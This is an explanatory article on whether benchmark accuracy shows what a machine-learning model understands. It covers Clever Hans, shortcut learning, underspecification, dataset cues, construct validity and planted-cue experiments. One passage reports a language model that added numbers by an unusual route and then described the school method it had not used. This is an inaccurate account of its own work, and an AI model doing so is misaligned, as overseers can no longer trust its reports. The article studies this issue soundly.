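# Whether test-set accuracy shows what a model understands when the data are too many to check by hand

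## Test-set accuracy, shortcuts and the meaning of "understanding"

Test-set accuracy, also called held-out accuracy, is how often a machine-learning model answers correctly on examples its developers kept out of its training. It is the usual measure of how good a model is. It is harder to tell whether it shows what a model understands, because a model can reach a right answer in more than one way, and a large dataset holds far more examples than any one person has read.

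### Training, testing and benchmarks

A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's answers match the correct ones on a large collection of examples, the training set. A high score on those examples proves little, because a model with enough parameters could store the answers. Developers therefore set aside part of their data before training, usually at random, as the test set.

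The University of Cambridge's *Dataset splitting* gives a small example. A developer has 1,000 items split equally between two classes; suppose they are film reviews, half favourable and half not. The developer trains on 900 and tests on the other 100. An existing method gets 68 of the 100 right and the developer's own method gets 64, while blind guessing would get about 50. The developer may be tempted to change a setting and test again, but each further test lets them fit the method to those particular 100 reviews, so ideally they test only once.

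The 100 reviews matter only as stand-ins for new reviews from the same source. A lecture from ML Foundations (2021) makes the same point about the 100,000 test images in ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. A random split gives a same-distribution test, in which the test examples come from the same place, by the same procedure, as the training examples. The test examples therefore share any peculiarities of the training examples.

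A benchmark is a dataset with a fixed test and scoring rule that developers use to compare their models. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the MMLU benchmark consists of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and technology executives report their company's score on it to shareholders. The essay accepts most of the standard criticisms of benchmarks but still credits them with driving progress in the field. It gives the most credit to ImageNet, which supported steady improvement in image recognition for nearly a decade. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls benchmarks the dominant method for evaluating models and therefore examines their construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Developers also use test scores to make decisions about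 safety and release, so a score that overstates an ability can do harm.

### Clever Hans

Psychologists faced the same difficulty with a horse. In Berlin in 1904, Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, exhibited a stallion named Hans that answered questions by tapping a forefoot. Hans appeared to add, read, spell, name musical notes and work out the weekday of a given date. *Clever Hans* (1911), the English edition of Oskar Pfungst's 1907 German book, reports what the psychologists found.

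The evidence did not support the obvious suspicion of trickery. Thousands of spectators, including professional trainers, had failed to find a signal, and Hans also answered strangers while von Osten was away. In September 1904 a group of thirteen men, including a circus manager, reported that they had found no tricks. Many people took this to mean that the horse could think, although the group had asked only whether the questioner was helping on purpose. In most demonstrations, the questioner knew the answer and stood where Hans could see him. Another hundred right answers under those conditions could not have shown whether Hans was calculating or reading the questioner.

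Pfungst, working with the psychologist Carl Stumpf, tested Hans under changed conditions from 13 October to 29 November 1904, mostly in a canvas tent that kept out interruptions. Other people, chiefly Pfungst, took von Osten's place as questioner. In some trials the questioner knew the answer, and in others nobody present did. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial so that a tired or sulky horse could not account for the difference between them. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so only Hans could know the sum. Hans then wore large blinders that hid the questioner from him.

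| What Pfungst tested | Usual condition | Changed condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | Questioner knew the answer: 98% right in 42 trials | Questioner did not know: 8% right in 49 trials |
| Adding two numbers | Questioner knew the sum: 29 right of 31 | Nobody present knew: 3 right of 31 |
| Answering with blinders on | Questioner in sight: 89% right in 56 trials | Questioner out of sight: 6% right in 35 trials |

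An earlier set of blinders was too small, and Hans strained to see around them. In more than a third of the trials, Pfungst could not tell whether the horse had seen the questioner. Hans answered correctly in 72% of those trials. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, so Hans seemed not to need any visual sign.

The sign turned out to be a movement of the head. After asking a question, people bent forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the number they expected, their heads jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. They were unaware of both movements. Pfungst confirmed the explanation by giving the signals deliberately. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4, stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, and got fourteen taps. Hans was not doing arithmetic, but had a remarkable skill at noticing movements that expert observers had missed for months.

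### Cues and shortcuts

The jerk of the head was a cue, meaning a feature that goes with the right answer but is not what the task is about. A shortcut is a way of answering that relies on a cue. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on the usual benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real use. This definition excludes rules that fail the benchmarks, which are simply bad rules, and rules that work everywhere, which do no harm. Researchers call a model a Clever Hans predictor if it gives right answers by a shortcut.

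In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules sort such pictures correctly: going by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing the network on new pictures with the same arrangement cannot show which rule it uses, because all three give the right answers. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, the network's accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to go by position.

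That last test contained a distribution shift, a difference between the data people tested a model on and the data they later use it on. Such shifts are common outside the laboratory. An image classifier that does well on cows in pastures may fail on a cow on a beach, because grass predicted "cow" as well as the animal did in the pasture images.

Some shortcuts reflect patterns in the world, and others come from the way people collect data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates both with a model that sorts birds into land birds and water birds. Water birds spend more time near water, so the background correlates with the label in any representative collection of photographs. A photographer's signature that appears only on the water-bird pictures is an accident of collection, like the source tag on a well-known set of horse pictures. Whether either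 feature is a shortcut depends on what someone wants the model to do. If the task were to sort birds by habitat, the background would be the right feature to use. The training data usually do not specify the intended task, because they contain pictures and labels but not the reasons the labels are right.

Three other problems can make a score misleading, and they call for different remedies. Overfitting means learning details of the training examples that do not hold for other examples, even from the same source. An overfitted model does well in training and badly on the test set, so ordinary testing detects overfitting. A model that relies on a shortcut does well on the test set too, because the test set contains the same cue.

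If the answer key, the set of answers that count as correct, contains mistakes, the benchmark is faulty. A model that does the task properly then loses marks, and one that reproduces the mistakes gains them.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or their answers, in a model's training data. A contaminated model may have no general rule and only recall the item. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treats this separately from shortcut learning. It cites work in which language models scored higher on public mathematics benchmarks than on equivalent private questions. The gap tended to be larger for models that were more likely to reproduce their training examples. The problem has grown because developers now train models on huge collections of web text. As the Max Planck Institute's essay notes, testers then do not know what the model was trained on.

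### The cost of reading a whole dataset

The obvious remedy would be to read the data and look for cues, but this takes a long time. ImageNet's most widely used training set has about 1.28 million images. At ten seconds an image, one person would need about 3,560 hours, or 89 forty-hour weeks, to see each image once, without time to take notes. MMLU is smaller, but at one minute a question it would still take about 234 hours.

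Even looking at every image would not be enough to rule out shortcuts, because a cue is a pattern across many examples, and a single picture of a cow on grass looks normal. Geirhos and colleagues also point to predictive patterns in images so fine that people can hardly see them. They think gathering more data doesn't help much, since a bigger collection from the same kind of source usually has the same regularities.

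### Three signs of understanding

Philosophers disagree about whether the word "understanding" fits computer models. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe one camp that uses the word freely, another that allows only talk of statistics and pattern-matching, and a third that finds the question idle as long as the answers are right. Their own argument starts from a doctor who has asked a model about a puzzling case. A score of 95% on a diagnostic benchmark gives the doctor some reason to trust the model, but a model could also reach that score through shortcuts, and the doctor consulted it precisely because this case is unusual. To decide whether to trust its answer, the doctor must ask whether the model tracks what the diagnosis depends on. Queloz and Beckmann argue that this is a question about understanding, even if the doctor doesn't use the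 word.

Interpreting the evidence about benchmarks requires only a modest definition of "understanding". A model understands a task to the extent that it bases its answers on what the task is about. Researchers have looked for this kind of understanding in three places.

Researchers can remove the cue, or make it point to the wrong answer, and see whether the answers are still right. Pfungst used this method. It requires no theory of what goes on inside the horse or the model, but it can reveal reliance only on cues that the changed test disturbs.

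They can also check whether a model uses a concept consistently across tasks. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measures how often a model applies a concept the same way when producing something as when judging. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) why this check matters more for models than for people. An exam can be short because people misunderstand things in a few familiar ways. For example, somebody who can define a haiku can nearly always recognise one. A model's errors may not follow the same pattern. The seven models they tested, all since superseded, defined literary, game-theoretic and psychological concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, the models still failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example of it, and they misjudged roughly 27% of ready-made examples,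 compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft", and then correctly denied that the two words rhyme.

The remaining option is to examine the model's internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes behavioural study, which works from a model's inputs and outputs, from mechanistic study, which examines the computation between them. Queloz and Beckmann say that a suitable mechanism's internal states should correspond to the parts of the subject that matter for the task, and should control the answer.

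A model can show one of these signs without the others. Queloz and Beckmann describe a language model that added 36 and 59 by two parallel routes, one estimating a total near 92 and the other working out that the last digit was 5. Together these gave the correct answer, 95, by an unusual but sound method. But when the model was asked how it got the answer, its explanation was the method taught in school, carrying the one, which it had not used. A model can also be consistent without being correct, if it misapplies a concept in the same way every time.

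Accuracy both overstated and understated how often models found the intended idea in a study of ConceptARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles built around simple ideas such as "inside and outside". The solver sees a few grids before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to state their rule as well as give the answer. With the grids written out as numbers, OpenAI's o3 solved up to 77% of the puzzles, against 73% for people, but the models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did. In one puzzle the intended answer was the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the rarest values, sorting them by their code numbers and taking the second, which fits the examples and happens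 to give the right grid. When the same puzzles came as images, o3's accuracy fell to between 6% and 29%, depending on the settings. A substantial share of the models' rules for the images were the intended ones, but the models failed to apply them correctly. Stated rules are imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer, although the grid did follow from the rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined.

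A model with a sound mechanism can also give wrong answers. One small model in Queloz and Beckmann's survey predicted the turns of Manhattan taxis. Its turns were nearly always legal on ordinary trips, but it went badly wrong when researchers forced long detours on it. Its builders concluded that it had not recovered the street map, but a later analysis found an accurate map in its internal states. The errors came from the part that tracked the taxi's position.

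Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, report a milder split in recent open-weight models. They wrote 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each, so that a rule based on an incidental colour or arrangement would probably fail on at least one. The best model got 63% of the grids right but solved all ten on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Inside the models, the puzzles still fell into clear groups, but these matched the operation required (recolouring, removing or moving something) better than the concepts the puzzles were meant to test.

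## Theory: what a high score implies and what it does not

### The held-out guarantee

A score on held-out examples estimates how accurate the model would be on unlimited further examples from the same source. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* gives three conditions for trusting the estimate: the test examples must have played no part in training or tuning the model, they must be independent random draws from one source, and there must be enough of them.

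Statistics also supplies a margin of error. If a model gets a share p of n test items right, the usual 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If developers drew many new test sets and calculated a 95% confidence interval from each, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the model's true accuracy. For a score of 95% on 10,000 items, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.0475/10,000), or about 0.4 percentage points.

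This guarantee holds for a model of any size or design, even if nobody reads the examples. But the formula uses only the number of examples and the share answered correctly, so it gives the same result however the model arrived at its answers.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose each of the 10,000 items has a yes-or-no answer, and a cue matches the answer key on 9,500 of them. Model A does the intended task and is right 95% of the time, whether the cue is helpful or misleading. Model B always gives the answer the cue points to, without doing the task, and also scores 95%.

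| Items | Number | A gets right | B gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue agrees with the key | 9,500 | about 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Cue contradicts the key | 500 | about 475 | 0 |
| All | 10,000 | about 9,500 | 9,500 |

Models A and B both score 95%, give or take 0.4 points. If the developers collected a million test items, a hundred times as many, the margin would be ten times narrower, about 0.04 points either way, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of items. Both models would still score 95%, so the extra items would only give a more precise estimate of the accuracy they share.

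The same point can be expressed with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is true. Multiplying the earlier odds between the hypotheses by this ratio gives the updated odds. If the items are random draws, the chance of exactly 9,500 right answers is about 1.8% for both A and B, so the ratio is 1 and the score is not evidence for one method over the other. Someone who thought B four times as likely as A before the test should still think so afterwards.

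A single item on which the cue misleads is better evidence for telling A from B than the million items are. A has a 95% chance of getting it right and B has none, so one right answer rules out B. One wrong answer favours B by 20 to 1, and two favour it by 400 to 1 if A's errors are independent. Such items are hard to find, because they make up one in twenty here and a person who has not noticed the cue cannot pick them out.

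A high score can rule out some shortcuts. A cue that agrees with the answer key on 60% of items cannot by itself produce a score of 95%. If a model scored 99% on the test above, it would have 9,900 right answers, at most 9,500 of them on items where the cue helps. It must then have answered at least 400 of the 500 misleading items correctly, which B could never do. A rule that combined several cues might still get that many right. How strongly a high score supports a claim of understanding therefore depends on how well the best available shortcut would score, which people seldom know for a large dataset.

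### Underspecification

A and B are invented, but ordinary training can produce models that differ in a similar way. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about equally good held-out scores. Which model the developers get may then depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number the computer uses to generate its random choices during training.

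The simplest illustration from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic. A standard model of an outbreak has two unknowns: the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease, and the average time D for which they stay infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.3 a day both when β is 0.5 a day and D is 5 days, and when β is 0.35 a day and D is 20 days. These two versions fit the first weeks equally well, but about 23% of the population is infected at the peak in the first and about 58% in the second. In the simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, versions that fitted the early data equally well predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

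The researchers then looked for the same thing in large neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet and changed only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. They averaged 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of those images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's score on the standard images was a poor predictor of its score on the altered ones.

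A second experiment comes closer to the case of A and B, because it measured reliance on a particular cue. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers then tested them on sentences in which the grammar determined the answer but a stereotype about occupations could interfere, and compared each version's gender bias for each occupation with the actual share of women in it. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across versions. Versions with nearly the same accuracy therefore relied on gender to quite different degrees.

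The effect was weaker in some cases. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the spread among the ResNet-50 copies was only about twice the usual one. For a classifier of skin conditions, chance could explain most of the extra variation within groups of patients with the same skin type. Pixelation also made every copy perform much worse, which is a separate problem from the differences between them.

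D'Amour and colleagues separate underspecification from cases in which the wrong method scores higher on the test. If the cue in the earlier example agreed with the key on 97% of items, B would outscore A, and developers who chose by score would choose B. Something similar happened with a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs did not show, so a model that ignored the ink would have scored lower. In an underspecified problem, a sound model scores as well as any other, so developers could use it without losing accuracy, but they need something other than the score to find it.

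### Competency problems

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) examines where cues come from and whether a bigger dataset would dilute them. It starts from the strict view that, in a test of language understanding, no single word should give any information about the answer. If there are two possible answers, each should be right in exactly half of the examples that contain a given word. The paper calls a task that meets this condition a competency problem. Its example is the word "amazing" in a film review. The word usually accompanies praise, but it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader would not judge the review by that word alone.

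Real datasets break the condition because the people who write or select the examples have habits. Gardner and colleagues model a habit as rejection. For example, a writer might draw reviews from a perfectly balanced supply, but discard each unfavourable review containing "amazing" with probability r and draw again. On average, the writer keeps 1 − r unfavourable "amazing" reviews for every favourable one, so the favourable share of "amazing" reviews is 1/(2 − r). That share is 50% with no habit (r = 0) and 52.6% when r = 0.1.

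To detect such habits, they use a standard test statistic:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs in the dataset, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that go with a particular answer, and p₀ is the share expected if the word were uninformative, which is one half when there are two answers. The larger z is, the harder it is to attribute the imbalance to chance. For the mild habit that gives 52.6%, z is about 0.5 if the word occurs 100 times, which is unremarkable, but about 5.3 at 10,000 occurrences and 53 at a million. Gardner and colleagues checked 28,000 words at once in a collection of sentence pairs, so they needed a strict threshold, a z of about 5. Many words still exceeded it, including some as ordinary as "for" and "to".

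A larger dataset thus has more detectable cues but not stronger ones, since the share stays at 52.6% however many examples the writer produces. Recruiting more writers helps only to the extent that their habits differ, and shared instructions or stereotypes make their habits more alike. A cue can have a large z and still be of little use, since a word that favours one answer 52.6% of the time would hardly help a model on its own. But a model can combine many weak cues. A majority vote among a hundred independent cues of that strength would be right about 70% of the time.

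The main objection is that some of these correlations are legitimate. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, considers the sentence "the pizza was amazing" in a collection of reviews by people who like pizza. Both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with praise, so the strict definition treats them alike. But changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the sentence as praise, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" makes it a complaint. It is also much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" for things they hate.

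Eisenstein also shows that single words can correlate with the right answer even when no writer is biased. A reviewer can praise a dish by saying that it was delicious or that it wasn't disappointing. The adjective and the negation would both be uninformative only if reviewers used negation in exactly half of their praise and exactly half of their complaints, and nobody writes like that. Eisenstein concludes that identifying the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task. A correlation is harmful if changing the word would not change the right answer.

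In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) define two probabilities that measure the distinction. A feature's necessity is the chance that the right answer would change if something else replaced it. Its sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different answer would produce the answer in question. A director's name in a film review is low on both, so a good model should ignore it. The word "not" is often necessary but seldom sufficient, so a good model has to use it together with the words around it, and goes wrong only if it treats "not" as enough to determine the answer.

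Many dataset builders try to remove cues by balancing the data. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, show how this can fail with four training phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once with each answer, so no single word predicts the answer. A model could still memorise the pairs, and having learned that "very good" is positive, it would misread "not very good". If the builders balanced the pairs as well, the data would contain nothing to learn from. Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that builders should remove every default association. They regard some defaults as part of understanding language, such as assuming that a question about "the president", with no date given, means the current one.

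These objections weaken the claim that every single-word correlation is spurious, but not the finding that a bias in how people collect examples persists however large the dataset is. The z-test is therefore best used to find candidate spurious correlations, which a person who knows the task must then judge. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is a useful feature if the aim is only to sort film reviews, but they object to it when the aim is to test whether a machine understands how people express opinions. The same score on the same dataset can therefore be adequate for the first purpose but not the second.

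### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had to deal with this dependence because they cannot observe intelligence or personality directly and must infer them from tests. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* borrows from them the idea that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. It writes such an interpretation as M(F) ∧ A → I, where the measured scores M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, imply a conclusion I. In the two-model example, M is 95%. Concluding that the model does the task also requires the assumption, missing here, that no shortcut would have scored as well.

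Different conclusions need different assumptions, which the essay sorts into five kinds.

| Kind of validity | What must hold | What one may then conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | The test items are independent of the model, random draws from one source, and numerous enough | The model will do as well on more data of the same kind |
| External | Results hold up on related datasets and under other scoring rules | It will do as well on other relevant benchmarks |
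| Content | The items and the scoring rule represent the task properly | It is that good at the task itself |
| Consequential | The scoring rule reflects the costs of errors, and the test matches the intended use | It will be that useful in practice |
| Auxiliary | The models tried are varied enough, and the data include all the relevant information | Nobody could do much better on this task |

On ImageNet, the best reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. The essay accepts that better models on ImageNet tend to be better at image classification, because the ranking of models largely carries over to other image datasets. It rejects the stronger conclusion that error rates in image classification generally fell by as much. Dog breeds make up 120 of the benchmark's 1,000 categories, so it does not represent what people want to classify. The scoring rule also counted an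 answer as right if the correct label was among the model's five guesses, so a model that guessed "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer would get full marks.

Interpreting a low score also requires assumptions. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers tried to predict events in the lives of young people, and every model did poorly. Some wondered whether such events are inherently unpredictable. To conclude that, they would have to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as too few families in the data or important influences that nobody had recorded.

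Benchmark builders often leave such assumptions unsupported. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 expert reviewers select and examine 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models, published between 2018 and 2024 at leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions concerned something contested, such as "harmlessness". Evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to appeared in 53.4% of the papers. When comparing models, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so most omitted even the margin of error that the held-out method provides.

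Their examples show how a test can measure too little or too much. The American mathematics competition AIME forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's success on old AIME problems is therefore a poor guide to how it handles awkward numbers. As for measuring too much, 21.1% of the benchmarks asked for at least some answers in a structured data format such as JSON, so a model may understand the question and still lose the mark for its layout.

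The review measures what papers reported. A benchmark may be valid even if its builders gave no evidence for it, and the reviewers counted some slight evidence, such as a statement that the design captured users' intentions better. Their judgements were also somewhat uncertain. When Bean and colleagues had 46 papers reviewed twice, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The percentages are therefore approximate, but 16% is low enough to leave little doubt that statistical comparison was uncommon.

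### Morgan's Canon and the replies to it

Geirhos and colleagues offer a cautious default for when a score cannot separate two explanations. Their "Morgan's Canon for machine learning" is that nobody should credit a model with a high-level ability for a result that shortcut learning can adequately explain. They adapt it from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan, who advised in 1903 against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process when a lower one would do. They think people need such a rule because they find it hard to imagine anyone solving a problem in a way other than their own. In one experiment, rats found their way through a maze by smelling the paint, although they appeared to be using subtle differences of colour, which rats see poorly.

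The Canon sets the prior odds. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves those odds unchanged, so a person's conclusion depends on the default they started with. The Canon is therefore a policy about who bears the burden of proof, and a person can reasonably adopt it where overrating a model would be harmful. It also requires the sceptic to show that the shortcut adequately explains the result. In the earlier example, B's rule explains a score of 95% but not one of 99%. Geirhos and colleagues suggest testing a deliberately limited model, such as one that is given only small patches of an image. If the limited model does surprisingly well, a shortcut may be enough to explain the original score.

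Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, accepts the Canon as a corrective but objects to judging machines against a flattering picture of people. People exploit badly designed scoring too. Some players of the video game Fallout 4 spent twelve hours at a stretch building and dismantling statues of a baseball player because each one earned a few points. Observers blame the game's design rather than concluding that the players can't understand it. Geirhos and colleagues make a similar comparison with a student who memorizes a textbook and does well in a multiple-choice exam.

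A person or model that takes a shortcut may still have the ability being tested, since either might do the task properly if no shortcut were available. But the score is poor evidence of that ability, just as a good grade is poor evidence that a rote learner understands the material. Buckner leaves language out of the argument, so it applies most directly to image classifiers and game-playing systems.

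Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers have learned to distrust a model's successes but often take its failures at face value. For example, one group found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few worked examples, they did as well as the people or better. By the same reasoning about likelihoods, a failure that a capable but poorly instructed model would also produce is weak evidence that the ability is missing.

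They also warn against calling a method a shortcut merely because no human would use it. A network can add by a strange but general procedure, but not by looking up stored sums, because then it has no answer for a sum it has not seen. On this view, a process is "lower" in the Canon's sense if it breaks down sooner in new cases, regardless of how closely it resembles human thought. That standard is better here because people can test it by changing the cases.

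Finally, a benchmark score can be taken to show only that a model predicts well, not that it has an ability, and for that the three conditions of the held-out guarantee are enough. A company that wants to sort more reviews from the same website can use either A or B. But people usually want a benchmark to show more than this. Many benchmarks are presented as tests of an ability, and reasoning alone was the subject of 18.5% of those that Bean and colleagues reviewed. Even the claim about prediction depends on the new reviews being like those in the test set. If the company moved to another website, where the cue agreed with the right answer only 60% of the time, A would still get 95% right and B would get 60%. The company could not have told from the original score which model it had.

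## Controlled experiments: training data with a planted cue

Researchers can test whether a model relies on a particular cue by planting it in the training data. They decide how often the cue matches the correct answer, train a model on the data, and test it on examples where the cue is missing or points to the wrong answer. The drop in accuracy shows how much the model relied on the cue.

Geirhos and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind with stars and moons, using position as the planted cue. Their network was fully connected, with separate parameters for each place in the picture, so it could easily learn where the stars usually were. They point out that a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, could not have used position. It could still have counted white pixels, but a test with shapes of random sizes would show if it did.

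### Cue strength and ease of extraction

Position and shape predicted the answer equally well in those pictures, so predictive strength cannot explain why the network relied on position. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the answer) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input).

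The researchers built artificial datasets in which they could separately set how predictive and how available each feature was. Each example began as two numbers, one for the intended feature and one for the shortcut. Each number varied around +μ for one answer and −μ for the other, with a standard deviation of 1, so a larger μ made the feature more predictive. The number's sign matches the answer 90% of the time when μ is 1.28, and 85% of the time when μ is 1.04. The researchers then multiplied each number by a factor *a* and spread the pair over a list of 100 numbers, which was the network's input. A larger *a* made a feature more available because the feature took up more of the input.

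The best possible classifier would also use the shortcut somewhat in such data, so the researchers measured how much more each network relied on it than that classifier did. When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut was right only 85% of the time but its *a* was 64 times the intended feature's, the networks still relied on it too much, and networks with more layers did so to a greater degree. Linear models, which only take weighted sums of their inputs, were relatively unbiased.

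Hermann and colleagues also derived that, in very wide networks with one hidden layer, the feature with the larger product *a* × μ has more influence on the answer. μ is about 1.04 for a cue that is right 85% of the time and 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time, so the cue has more influence once its *a* is more than about 1.23 times the feature's. The derivation uses several approximations, so the exact threshold may not hold for practical networks.

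In images, a feature can be more available because it covers more pixels. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the answer, and an image classifier relied on the larger shape even when the smaller one was more reliable. They then trained classifiers on photographs of land and water birds, where the bird indicated the correct answer 99% of the time and the background did so less often. The classifiers used the background much more than its reliability justified. On pictures where the bird and background indicated different answers, accuracy rose when the researchers made the bird larger, removed patches of the background or removed the background's colour.

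### Simplicity bias

A feature can also be easy to use because the rule that connects it to the answer is simple. Researchers had often credited simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules, with helping neural networks do well on new data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) looked for its drawbacks in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*.

The researchers measured simplicity by the number of cut-offs a rule needs. For their simplest feature, low values meant one answer and high values the other, which takes one cut-off. For a complex feature, the two answers alternated in five or seven bands along the scale, which takes four or six cut-offs. To find out which features a trained network used, they replaced one feature's values with those from other randomly chosen examples and left everything else unchanged.

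In one dataset, a single simple feature and 249 complex ones each determined the answer completely. Scrambling all 249 complex features did not change how well the network separated the two answers, but scrambling the simple one reduced its performance to chance. Yet when the researchers removed the simple feature from the training data, networks of the same kind learned to use the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy. This supports Buckner's point that a model may take a shortcut on a task it could have learned to do properly.

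Shah and colleagues put a handwritten 0 above every photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 above every photograph of a truck. Four standard image classifiers scored 100% by using the digit, and changing the vehicle had no effect on their answers. One of the four distinguished the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

The researchers then made the simple feature less reliable. It gave no information about 10% of the examples, so a network that used it alone would get 90% right plus half of the remaining 10%, or 95%. A network that used any one of the complex features could still score 100%. The trained networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9%, and their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers scrambled the simple feature. A developer comparing scores would have chosen a network that used the complex features, but training did not produce one, even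 after the researchers searched over its main settings.

These datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their findings extend to real data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) define the idea rigorously for small networks in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. In more realistic images, models usually rely on a cue only partly, as the bird classifiers did.

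### Several cues at once

Real photographs usually contain more than one possible cue. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two planted cues. Each picture shows a car in the middle, and the task is to say whether it is an urban type, such as a hatchback, or a country type, such as a truck. The cues are the background, which is an urban or a country scene, and a second object to the right, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each cue matches the car in 95% of the training pictures, independently of the other, so both match in 90.25% of the pictures and both mislead in 0.25%. There are 8,000 training pictures, according to the paper's 2023 supplement, so both cues mislead in about 20 of them.

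An image classifier trained in the standard way scored 97.6% on pictures mixed as in the training data. Its accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background was misleading, 11.2 points lower when only the object was, and 69.2 points lower when both were. The last drop is much larger than the first two combined, and it left accuracy at about 28%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who knew about and tested for only one cue would have badly underestimated the problem.

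Li and colleagues then tried to suppress the cues. Several methods need labels that record the state of a cue in each picture. One of these, Group DRO, gives extra weight during training to whichever group of pictures the model performs worst on.

| Training method | Accuracy on the training mix | Change when background misleads | Change when object misleads | Change when both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
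| Standard | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labelled | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labelled | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labelled | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Another method (DI), both labelled | 89.0% | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Suppressing one cue made the model rely more on the other. When both cues were labelled, DI nearly removed the gaps, but accuracy on the training mix fell by 8.6 points. A developer choosing between these models by ordinary test-set accuracy would have kept the one that relied most on the cues.

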